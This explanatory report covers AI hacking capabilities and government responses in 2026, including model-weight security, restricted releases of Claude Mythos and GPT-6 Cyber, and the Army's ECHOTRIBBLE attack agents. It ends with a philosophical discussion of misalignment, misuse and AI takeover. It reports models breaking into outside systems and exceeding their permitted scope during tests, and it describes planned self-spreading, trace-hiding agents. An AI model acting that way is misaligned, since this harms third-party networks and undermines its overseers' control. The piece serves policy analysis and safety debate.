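According to the same account, workers at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 and obtained a digital key to several of its models. They could access one of these, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the workers never reached the models' parameters.

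Anthropic also found that it had let outside contractors use its models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure in the company's report. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have caught. A review of saved conversations, done only afterward, found no evidence of worrying misuse. Both incidents involved use of a running model, so they show more about how hard it is to supervise contractors than about how easily someone could steal the parameters.

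RAND grades the protection of a model's parameters on a scale from 1, which stops amateurs, to 5, which should stop the most capable states. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 measures for level 3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to twelve months. In December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below this level. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

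Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. It believes no leading developer's protections cover these threats. Leaving out insiders is especially worrying after the anthrax letters, because the FBI's suspect was a trusted expert authorized to work in the laboratory.

A government might protect a model better than a company can, although the NSA and the CIA both lost hacking tools despite having guards, clearances and secret networks. Governments also have secret intelligence about foreign hackers and the power to investigate their staff closely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could already use proven technology to build a data centre that runs trained models at the highest level of security. A government that wanted only to find and fix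 software flaws could keep its system there, cut off from outside networks, and send out only the repairs, but one that wanted to attack foreign computers would need outside connections.

RAND warns that the know-how behind a model is harder to protect than its parameters, because that knowledge is spread across people and documents. AI also poses a risk that the older tools did not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that some models have broken into outside computers during tests.

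Secrecy would do more damage after the theft of a model than it did with EternalBlue. Once Microsoft knew about the flaw that EternalBlue used, it could fix it, and every updated computer was then safe from the tool. Nobody can patch a stolen AI model, so software makers can only repair the flaws it might find, and there could be thousands of them. If the government hides the theft, or takes a year to notice it as the CIA did, software makers won't know that they need to hurry. A government makes this worse if it keeps some of the flaws its system finds secret for its own spying, because a thief with the same model can find them too.

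Better security also takes time. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' protections, says that stopping a state like China would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports her warning that these steps could slow AI development. A government that starts a project because it fears being a few months behind will find that delay hard to accept.

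## What did governments do in 2026 when AI hacking ability began to spread?

From April 2026, AI companies had models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they limited who could buy them. Over the next eight months, the American government mostly worked to counter the danger by organising repairs to software and testing new models. But in June it also issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend two models, and the US Army began looking for a company to build AI agents that could attack foreign networks.

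The table sorts the main steps by type. *Restricting* means limiting who can use a capability, which is one way to counter people who don't have it yet.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview only with selected partners | Restricting, to give partners time to counter |
| June 2 | President Trump orders faster repairs and voluntary testing | Mostly countering |
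| June 12 | The government bars foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | Restricting |
| October 8 | The US Army picks a bid to build AI attack agents | Probably matching |
| November 5 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers | Restricting, to give customers time to counter |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free Linux operating system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. The company offered up to $100 million worth of use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

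In a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about. It described three that developers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
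- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine when combined.

The total comes from Anthropic, but TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that others, including Firefox maker Mozilla, confirmed the model's ability.

Developers couldn't fix flaws as quickly as the model found them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once developers fix a flaw, Anthropic can reveal the details, and anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April.

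Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds 3,000 flaws and developers fix 100 a week. They will finish in 30 weeks, or about seven months, the longest that open-weight models took to catch up in AISI's tests. If they fix only 50 a week, half the flaws will still be open when attackers can download a comparable model. So a head start helps much less if nobody pays for more people to fix the flaws.

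Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who wouldn't use them safely, and it didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. But it also argued that the same abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

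### OpenAI's wider access

In late April the White House was still negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA, which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, already had the model, and so did CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose mainly defensive work includes protecting civilian government networks, did not.

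Meanwhile, OpenAI moved quickly to offer a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign governments. Axios described the company as taking advantage of the confusion, and it stood to gain customers. It also makes such models to help security teams find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

The companies had similar aims but differed over how many defenders to trust with their models. A small group leaves out most of the people who maintain software, so a larger one can repair more. But a larger group is also harder to watch and gives thieves more accounts to steal. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a short list of partners, but workers at its data-labelling contractors still used the model without permission for about two weeks that April.

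Government agencies that used either model were relying on a dangerous system they hadn't built. They were countering the threat if they used the model to repair networks, and closer to matching it if they used the model to break into networks. In May, CAISI also reached testing agreements with AI developers. Testing doesn't stop an attack, but officials can use it to learn how serious a capability is before they choose a response.

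### The June executive order

President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity followed months of reported debate within the administration, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, at an event to which the White House had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it.

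Most of the measures in the published text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), were forms of countering. Trump gave these instructions, among others:

- CISA should speed up the defence of civilian federal networks. It should also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.
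- The Treasury should set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate searches for flaws, confirm what the searchers found and decide which patches should go out first.
- The attorney general should give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The clearinghouse was meant to ease the shortage of repairs. If ten companies search the same program with similar models, they may report the same flaw to its developers ten times. A clearinghouse can merge the reports and put the most dangerous flaws first, but developers still have to write the fixes, and users such as hospitals have to install them.

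The order also told agencies to design secret tests of new models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models.

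This arrangement risked shortening other defenders' head start. If the government used all 30 days while the partners waited, the partners could lose between a seventh and a quarter of a head start of four to seven months. The wait would do less harm if rival developers could imitate the model only after its release, because they would be delayed too.

Early access could also help the NSA carry out attacks. The order provides for rules on how the government may use a model but doesn't limit that use to defense. After EternalBlue, software makers have reason to ask whether the NSA will report every flaw it finds with a borrowed model or keep some for spying.

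### What the NSA reportedly told a senator

Nine days after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, also leads the military's Cyber Command.

The remark spread widely online, often as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, had quoted Warner accurately but complained that people were repeating the quotation out of context. Rudd had been describing an authorised test, in which a team attacks its own side's networks to find weaknesses. *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* says security and cryptocurrency executives also called the popular version a misreading.

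Even in context, the claim is hard to assess. Warner was repeating a private briefing, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. The public doesn't know how many systems the testers chose, so "almost all" could mean nine systems out of ten, or hundreds of systems. It also doesn't know which systems they were or whether anyone was defending them. If the model started with an employee's password, the test would show much less than if it had to break in from outside.

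If the account is broadly right, it supports countering, because the government learned of holes in its own networks and could close them. Warner used it to argue for mandatory tests before a model's release, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Such tests would go further than Trump's voluntary scheme. But the account could also support matching, since a model that gets into American classified systems in hours might get into Chinese or Russian ones too.

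### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic introduced two more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to SAN, the company said it could comply only by suspending the models for all customers.

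The directive came a day after Warner's remark, so some people connected the two. Tom's Hardware suggested that the NSA test helped explain the ban. Anthropic instead attributed the shutdown to the directive and a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Both explanations could be true if knowing the test results made officials take the jailbreak more seriously, but there is no public proof that it did.

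The directive kept the models away from foreign spies who might have used them openly. It did nothing about criminals with open-weight models, and it shut out many people doing defensive work. Open-source projects have contributors all over the world, and OpenBSD, one of the systems Anthropic had helped repair, is based in Canada. Developers could still fix known flaws, but those who had relied on the new models could no longer use them to look for more. IBTimes UK reported that 200 firms kept access to AI with hacking abilities, so the loss may have been smaller than it first appeared.

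The government later lifted the restrictions. In October, Anthropic offered a newer model, Mythos 5.1, and its other leading models to security professionals who passed its checks. It created three levels of access so teams could apply for the one that suited their work, and it moved the Glasswing partners into a "Specialized Access" level.

### Are governments preparing to attack with AI?

The clearest public evidence concerns ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme to develop AI agents that hack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents the Army sent to possible contractors, which describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would find their own way through an enemy's network and disable or delete their targets. They would report back as little as possible and destroy themselves afterwards, ideally before the enemy noticed.

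*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the plans, using slides that the Army's partner organisation for the project has published. In one example, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the local network for more machines and spreads to a tablet and two computers, with a version of itself built for each. WannaCry and NotPetya also copied themselves from machine to machine, and NotPetya's spread far beyond Ukraine shows how hard such a weapon is to contain.

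Experts worry about what an agent would do on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether it might go through an American water utility that an enemy was using as a base and shut the utility down too. William Marcellino of RAND said that armed forces trust young corporals with loaded weapons because the corporals understand enough about the world to know when not to shoot. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes his view that current public AI lacks this understanding. The Army plans to give the agents triggers that determine what they attack and where, but it didn't answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage.

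The project may be far from complete. Stanciuc found that companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the Army and its partner chose one on October 8 without naming the company. The slides called for a prototype around November 23, about six months after the start of work, but there was still no contract on October 20. If the work takes six months, the prototype won't be ready before April 2027. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reported in October that it was unknown whether a working tool existed.

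It's also uncertain how far ECHOTRIBBLE is a response to a rival, and it counts as matching only if it is one. In January, three months before Mythos Preview appeared, the Pentagon announced a strategy to become an "AI-first" force. Emil Michael, its head of research, spoke of keeping up with America's own AI industry. Other officials reason more like the players in arms-race models. DefenseScoop reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's chief cyber adviser, said the service would be at a "disadvantage" if it failed to answer its adversaries' use of AI. He also acknowledged unsettled legal and policy questions about using autonomous agents in cyberspace.

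Other parts of the American military besides the Army are also interested in attack. After Project Glasswing began, Rudd announced a task force to get AI models from OpenAI, Google and others onto the most secret networks of the NSA and Cyber Command. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a *Politico* article for this, which relied on three unnamed people. Gizmodo read the same article as evidence of plans to turn the models into weapons. Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command who no longer speaks for it, told *Politico* that AI was becoming essential to both defense and offense. *Politico* also reported that Anthropic was open to offensive use of Mythos, so a company that restricts a model to keep it from attackers may still make an exception for its own government.

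The military has also been working on defence. In April the Army held an exercise with technology companies on how AI agents could help fend off constant cyberattacks during an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the exercise led to defensive projects. One of them, Project Griffin, would let agents detect intruders and respond to them together with a human operator.

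Army Cyber Command also set up Task Force Lexington in April to create agents for many cyber jobs. By August, according to DefenseScoop, agents were playing the attacker in tests of the Army's defences, and others were searching the Pentagon's networks every day. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the task force had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. This work is countering, though much of the skill would carry over to attack. A foreign government that learned of both these projects and ECHOTRIBBLE would probably pay more attention to ECHOTRIBBLE.

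The evidence about other countries is harder to interpret because most of it comes from their opponents or from companies. Suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude in attacks in 2025. That autumn, Google said it had seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukraine, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). In both cases, the state apparently did not need to develop a special system first.

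Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that took part in the Army's April exercise, wants the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch", or clear superiority, and could profit if the government agrees, so this second-hand report needs independent confirmation.

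Britain has acknowledged since 2020 that it has a National Cyber Force for offensive operations, but it keeps most details secret. AISI's public tests measure how well AI models can hack, not whether British forces use them for attack. Britain, China or other states could have a programme like ECHOTRIBBLE without any public evidence of it. Most of what the public knows about the American programme comes from a leak and a partly open contracting process.

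This secrecy makes the security dilemma worse. Chinese officials can now read about American agents that copy themselves and hide traces of their activity, but they can't inspect the safeguards or confirm the limits on the agents' use. American officials have similar reasons to fear whatever China is building, and each side can cite the other's secrecy as a reason to hurry.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised security research. The company rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale, up from "High" for its previous cyber model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave access first to a few vetted customers because of concern that the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. In April, OpenAI had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber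 widely to governments. By November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies looked more alike, with Anthropic admitting more security teams and OpenAI holding back its strongest model.

OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of Linux. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were new. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that developers had patched all the flaws, but IBTimes Australia says only that OpenAI had sent developers 304 critical findings with suggested patches.

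The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. Epoch AI's researchers spent roughly $1,000 on each working attack in their Firefox experiment. The two figures cover different kinds of work, but they suggest that defence doesn't cost much more per flaw than attack. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a defender has to fix nearly all of them, but one Linux patch can protect every machine that installs it.

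With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also tried to make a hacking model that stays within the area its users permit. The company's earlier models had broken into Hugging Face in July, so its researchers included a simulation of that incident in the training. In tests without the usual safety instructions, the new model went outside its permitted area in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These are OpenAI's own results, and outsiders have done little to verify them. A customer who runs the model hundreds of thousands of times could still see many violations, and one might be enough to damage a stranger's network.

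OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise such tools for government agencies and providers of essential services that can't afford them. Agencies that accept the subsidy will depend on the company, which chooses the safeguards and could withdraw the service.

### Did the restrictions protect the public?

The case for restriction is that developers repaired serious flaws before most attackers had a tool that could find them. Willison, an independent software developer, thought in April that Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview were necessary. By July the FBI hadn't seen anyone use AI hacking ability of this kind to exploit unknown flaws on a large scale. But criminals might have lacked that ability even without Anthropic's restrictions, or they might have used it without the FBI noticing.

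According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The objection is serious because a defender whose approved model refuses to test a patch may have to use a weaker model or release the patch untested.

How well a restriction works depends on whom it leaves out and how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 organisations each maintain software with 60 flaws that a new model can find. Each can fix 10 a month once it has access to the model. Suppose also that attackers will have a comparable open-weight model in six months, or sooner if someone leaks access to the restricted one.

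| Who gets the new model at first | Flaws still open when attackers get such a model |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including attackers | 6,000 |
| Half of the organisations | 3,000 |
| All 100 organisations, with no leak | 0 |
| All 100 organisations, with a leak after three months | 3,000 |

Any restriction in this example is better than immediate release to everyone. But giving all the organisations access is at least as good as giving it to half of them, provided nobody leaks it in the first three months. If the larger group would leak it within weeks, the smaller group is safer. The example also assumes that every organisation has enough staff to make repairs, but many small open-source projects don't.

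The restriction also becomes harmful if it outlasts the head start. Once attackers have a comparable model after six months, keeping the restricted model from the other half of the organisations only delays their repairs. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind at hacking, or about where leading models had been in March or April. Mythos Preview was well ahead of most models when it appeared in April, so it may have taken longer to match. But much of the original head start had probably gone by the time Anthropic widened access on October 6.

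The record of 2026 supports Anthropic's first restriction better than the government's June directive. Anthropic kept the model from the public while dozens of organisations used it to repair software. The directive took newer models away from defenders as well, including foreigners who maintain software that Americans depend on. The directive might have been justified if the jailbreak had let ordinary customers attack important systems, but Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, and the public hasn't seen enough evidence to judge.

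The most common attacks in 2026 used known flaws and models that criminals could already get, so restricting the strongest models would not have stopped them. In November the intelligence lead of the White House's cyber office warned that AI-driven attacks would make the traditional pace of cyber defence "no longer viable", according to Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks*. A rural hospital that takes a year to install a patch gains little from a six-month head start, even if an AI model finds the flaw on the first day.

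## If a malicious group launches a powerful AI system, should we hope that it works or that it fails?

Suppose a doomsday cult gets hold of a very capable AI system and orders it to shut down a country's power stations. Most people would hope that the system fails. But "fails" can mean three different things:

- The system does nothing useful, like the botulinum toxin that Aum Shinrikyo sprayed in 1990.
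- The system obeys the cult but is no match for the defenders, who have patched the power stations or cut off its computers.
- The system disobeys and pursues some aim that the cult never gave it.

| What happens | Who directs the system | What the public faces |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys and succeeds | The group | The harm that the group planned |
| It does nothing useful | Nobody | Little harm, though the group may try again |
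| It obeys, but defenders beat it | The group, until its defeat | Whatever harm it does first |
| It disobeys | Nobody | Anything from no harm to far more than the group planned |

Only the malicious group has reason to regret a system that is useless or defeated. The dilemma is whether to hope that a capable system obeys the group, which would then have a weapon, or disobeys it, in which case it may be beyond anyone's control.

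Some disobedience makes the public safer, such as when a system refuses to attack power stations because its developer trained it to refuse such orders. But a group that has the model's parameters can often remove that training. The question is harder when a system ignores its operators because it has aims of its own.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and *misaligned* if it has other goals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether an AGI that surpasses people at almost every kind of mental work would be more dangerous if it were aligned or misaligned.

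A misaligned AGI might try to take control of humanity, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather power and resources (an idea called *instrumental convergence*). An aligned AGI would instead give enormous power to whoever directs it, and that person could use it to dominate everyone else. This seems to require alignment, because people can't carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow their orders. Alignment therefore reduces the risk that the AGI takes control, but may increase the risk that the people directing it do.

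Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider objections to both halves of this dilemma. The philosopher Sharadin doubts that a misaligned system would seek extreme power, because more direct methods might serve its goal better and fighting humanity would have drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people. A system with a limited goal might need only modest power, but one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more. It could also gather power while using direct methods, just as people who need water to survive look after their health in other ways too.

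Another objection is that training may leave an AGI with no overall goal, only a collection of habits, each triggered by particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could still learn to plan, because planning is useful. Even without planning, it may have learned habits of gathering power because they worked during training. They concede that a misaligned system with limited goals, or one that relies on habits, may be less likely to attempt a takeover.

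The danger also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets out conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough. Limiting the system's capabilities can prevent the catastrophe and even make the system useful. The paper leaves open how far this result applies to models whose parameters stay fixed after training, as they usually do today.

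The mistakes of simple systems are poor evidence about powerful ones. The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that misaligned AI often does something harmless, such as comically mistranslating a name. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that people who fear a catastrophe worry about advanced agents that do unintended things competently. A bad translation is closer to a system that does nothing useful.

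Alignment doesn't inevitably lead to misuse. If an AGI followed the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left for it to exploit. This offers little reassurance when a malicious group operates the system, because the group would align it with its own goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore look at how developers train models. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. This makes the model more helpful, including to someone who has removed its safeguards for a harmful purpose. The researchers who introduced a related method, constitutional AI, acknowledged in 2022 that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

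They conclude that some current methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that the size of the increase is a "contingent empirical question". The tradeoff between misuse and loss of control has to be studied case by case, and there is no proof that reducing one danger must increase the other. They also don't think developers should give up on alignment. Kirk-Giannini points out that anyone who thinks alignment does more harm than good has to show that it adds more danger from misuse than it removes from loss of control.

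Some measures reduce both dangers, so defenders can do a lot before they know whether a system will obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest outside risk assessments before release, checks on who is buying computing power, and less racing between developers. They also favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* adds that monitoring an AI system takes much of the same equipment as monitoring its users.

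### When is an obedient system the lesser evil?

An obedient system is the lesser evil if its operators want something limited and the authorities can reach them. A ransomware gang wants money, so it needs victims who can pay. Police can arrest its members, and the gang may stop if they offer it a deal.

If nobody controls the system, there might be nobody to arrest or threaten. In a reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that deterrence requires some similarity in power, so people may have no way to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, who has access and who is watching them, but institutions can do little once a system strong enough to take over is loose.

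An obedient system is worse than a disobedient one if its operators want something terrible. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes a "genocidal human" who asks an AI system to find ways to destroy humanity. If the system obeyed, it would apply all of its ability to the worst possible result, whereas a disobedient system might have aims that barely involve people. Obedience is also bad if the operators want to rule permanently. Human control is preferable because people can be arrested or bargained with, and an obedient system could help these operators avoid both.

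The table compares three cases. The numbers are invented, on a scale where a global catastrophe counts as 1,000.

| Group and system | Expected harm if it obeys | Expected harm if it disobeys | Lesser evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang with a system of modest ability | 10 | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | Disobedience |
| Gang with a far more capable system | 40 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | Obedience |
| Cult with a far more capable system | 60% × 1,000 = 600 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | Disobedience |

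If the system is weak, it is usually better for it to disobey the group, since it is unlikely to do much harm by itself. If it is very capable, the answer depends on the group's aims and on how likely a disobedient system is to cause a catastrophe. If that chance were 70% instead of 10%, even the cult's control would be preferable. Nobody knows the real figure, so people who agree about the cult can still disagree about what to hope for.

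The hacking systems of 2026 belong near the top of the table. OpenAI's agents acted against the company's intentions when they broke into Hugging Face, but there is no sign that people were unable to stop them.

It also matters whether the system still follows its operators when they change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment *static* if a system shares its operators' present goals and *dynamic* if it continues to follow them as their goals change. Suppose police arrest the cult's leader and persuade him to call off the attack. A dynamically aligned system would stop, but a statically aligned one might continue with his old orders. But dynamic alignment also makes the system easier to misuse, because it lets the leader direct longer and more complicated plans.

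If a cult ordered its AI system to copy itself across the internet and never accept another command, the system would escape human control by obeying. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* argues that many people's choices combine to produce an outcome, so it may make no sense to trace that outcome to one party's values. A defender mainly needs to know whether anyone can still stop the system.

### Is it better for a dangerous system to fail early?

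If an AI system is going to fail at some point, it may be better for it to fail while it is still weak. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use this idea in *AI Safety* to argue that safety measures can make the world more dangerous.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

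1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

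It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, because the premises seem reasonable but the conclusion is hard to believe. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety in general, since some measures, such as locking a door, don't help anyone develop a more powerful threat.

A lot depends on whether failure is certain. Suppose a system would kill 40,000 people if it failed in its second year and 320,000 if it failed in its fifth. A safeguard that only postpones the failure from the second year to the fifth adds 280,000 deaths. But if the safeguard also cuts the chance of failure to one in ten, the expected number of deaths is 32,000, fewer than the 40,000 without it. The safeguard is worth having if it brings the chance of failure below one in eight.

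Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. It isn't enough to say that safety measures make failures rarer, because a rarer failure tends to come later and so be worse.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) provides a way to see what this requires. It treats loss of control as a *hazard*, the chance each month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is

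1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%

If the hazard stayed at 0.01, the chance of a catastrophe would reach about 70% after ten years and keep approaching 100%. If the hazard halved every year, it would add up to no more than 0.24, and the chance would never reach 22%. A catastrophe is therefore certain in the long run only if the hazard doesn't fall fast enough.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety measures will keep preventing disaster. First, every measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, each improvement in safety is harder to achieve than the last as safety nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Third, if people use AI to improve safety, the balance between safety and danger may fluctuate, and even a brief period in which danger outweighs safety could bring disaster.

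Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that fallible people and devices limit every safety technique, but propose combining several. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the risk remains one in ten. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many existing techniques share weaknesses, so the benefit lies between these extremes. If one event in a hundred would defeat every technique of a given kind, adding more of that kind could never bring the risk below 1%.

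The evidence doesn't settle whether optimists are right. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. The paper also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the three philosophers behind the climber argument, have made a weaker claim elsewhere. Svarc criticises *AI Survival Stories*, which they wrote with Goldstein, for not showing that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their arguments give reason to think alignment is less likely to succeed, but don't prove that it will fail. That dispute is about human extinction, and someone can consistently be less sure of extinction than of a disaster that kills 10,000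 people. But a reader who thinks failure is only probable needs to estimate how much each safety measure reduces that probability, and the climber argument no longer gives an automatic answer.

Another reply is mitigation, which accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards also depend on fallible people, and that some harm, such as death, is impossible to undo. Harm can also be much easier to cause than to reverse, just as throwing a stone into a pond is easy but cancelling the ripples takes extraordinary precision.

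Mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which a system fails. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year one or year nine, the average year is still five, but the average damage is 41. Making the timing less predictable can therefore do harm even if it doesn't delay the failure on average.

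They also concede that climbing higher might be safer overall if the cliff had handles fixed to it, which would help the climber avoid a fall and let her slow herself if she did fall. They don't object to ordinary mitigation either, unless it encourages people to build more powerful AI faster. A hospital's backups, for example, reduce the harm from a cyberattack without making any AI system stronger, so the argument is no reason to withhold them.

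Holists say that we should look beyond the first failure. Some argue that a bigger first failure teaches people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make things worse the first time, they will do so the next time too, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Other holists argue that AI will do enough good to outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

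The version they find hardest to answer concerns harm done before a disaster that nobody can prevent. Suppose a terrorist will destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be on the town and therefore much bigger, but we will still have saved 2,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village in this example, but they doubt that an AI catastrophe is as certain as the later attacks. A superintelligent system might ignore people, much as people ignore ants. Losing the village might also alert the town, and letting it be destroyed would save lives on balance if the warning cut the chance of the town's destruction by more than 2,000 in 30,000, or about seven percentage points. Whether a visible AI failure would reduce the risk of a later catastrophe enough depends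 on how people react to it. Safety measures might also bring the final disaster closer by attracting investors. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the overall effect is complicated.

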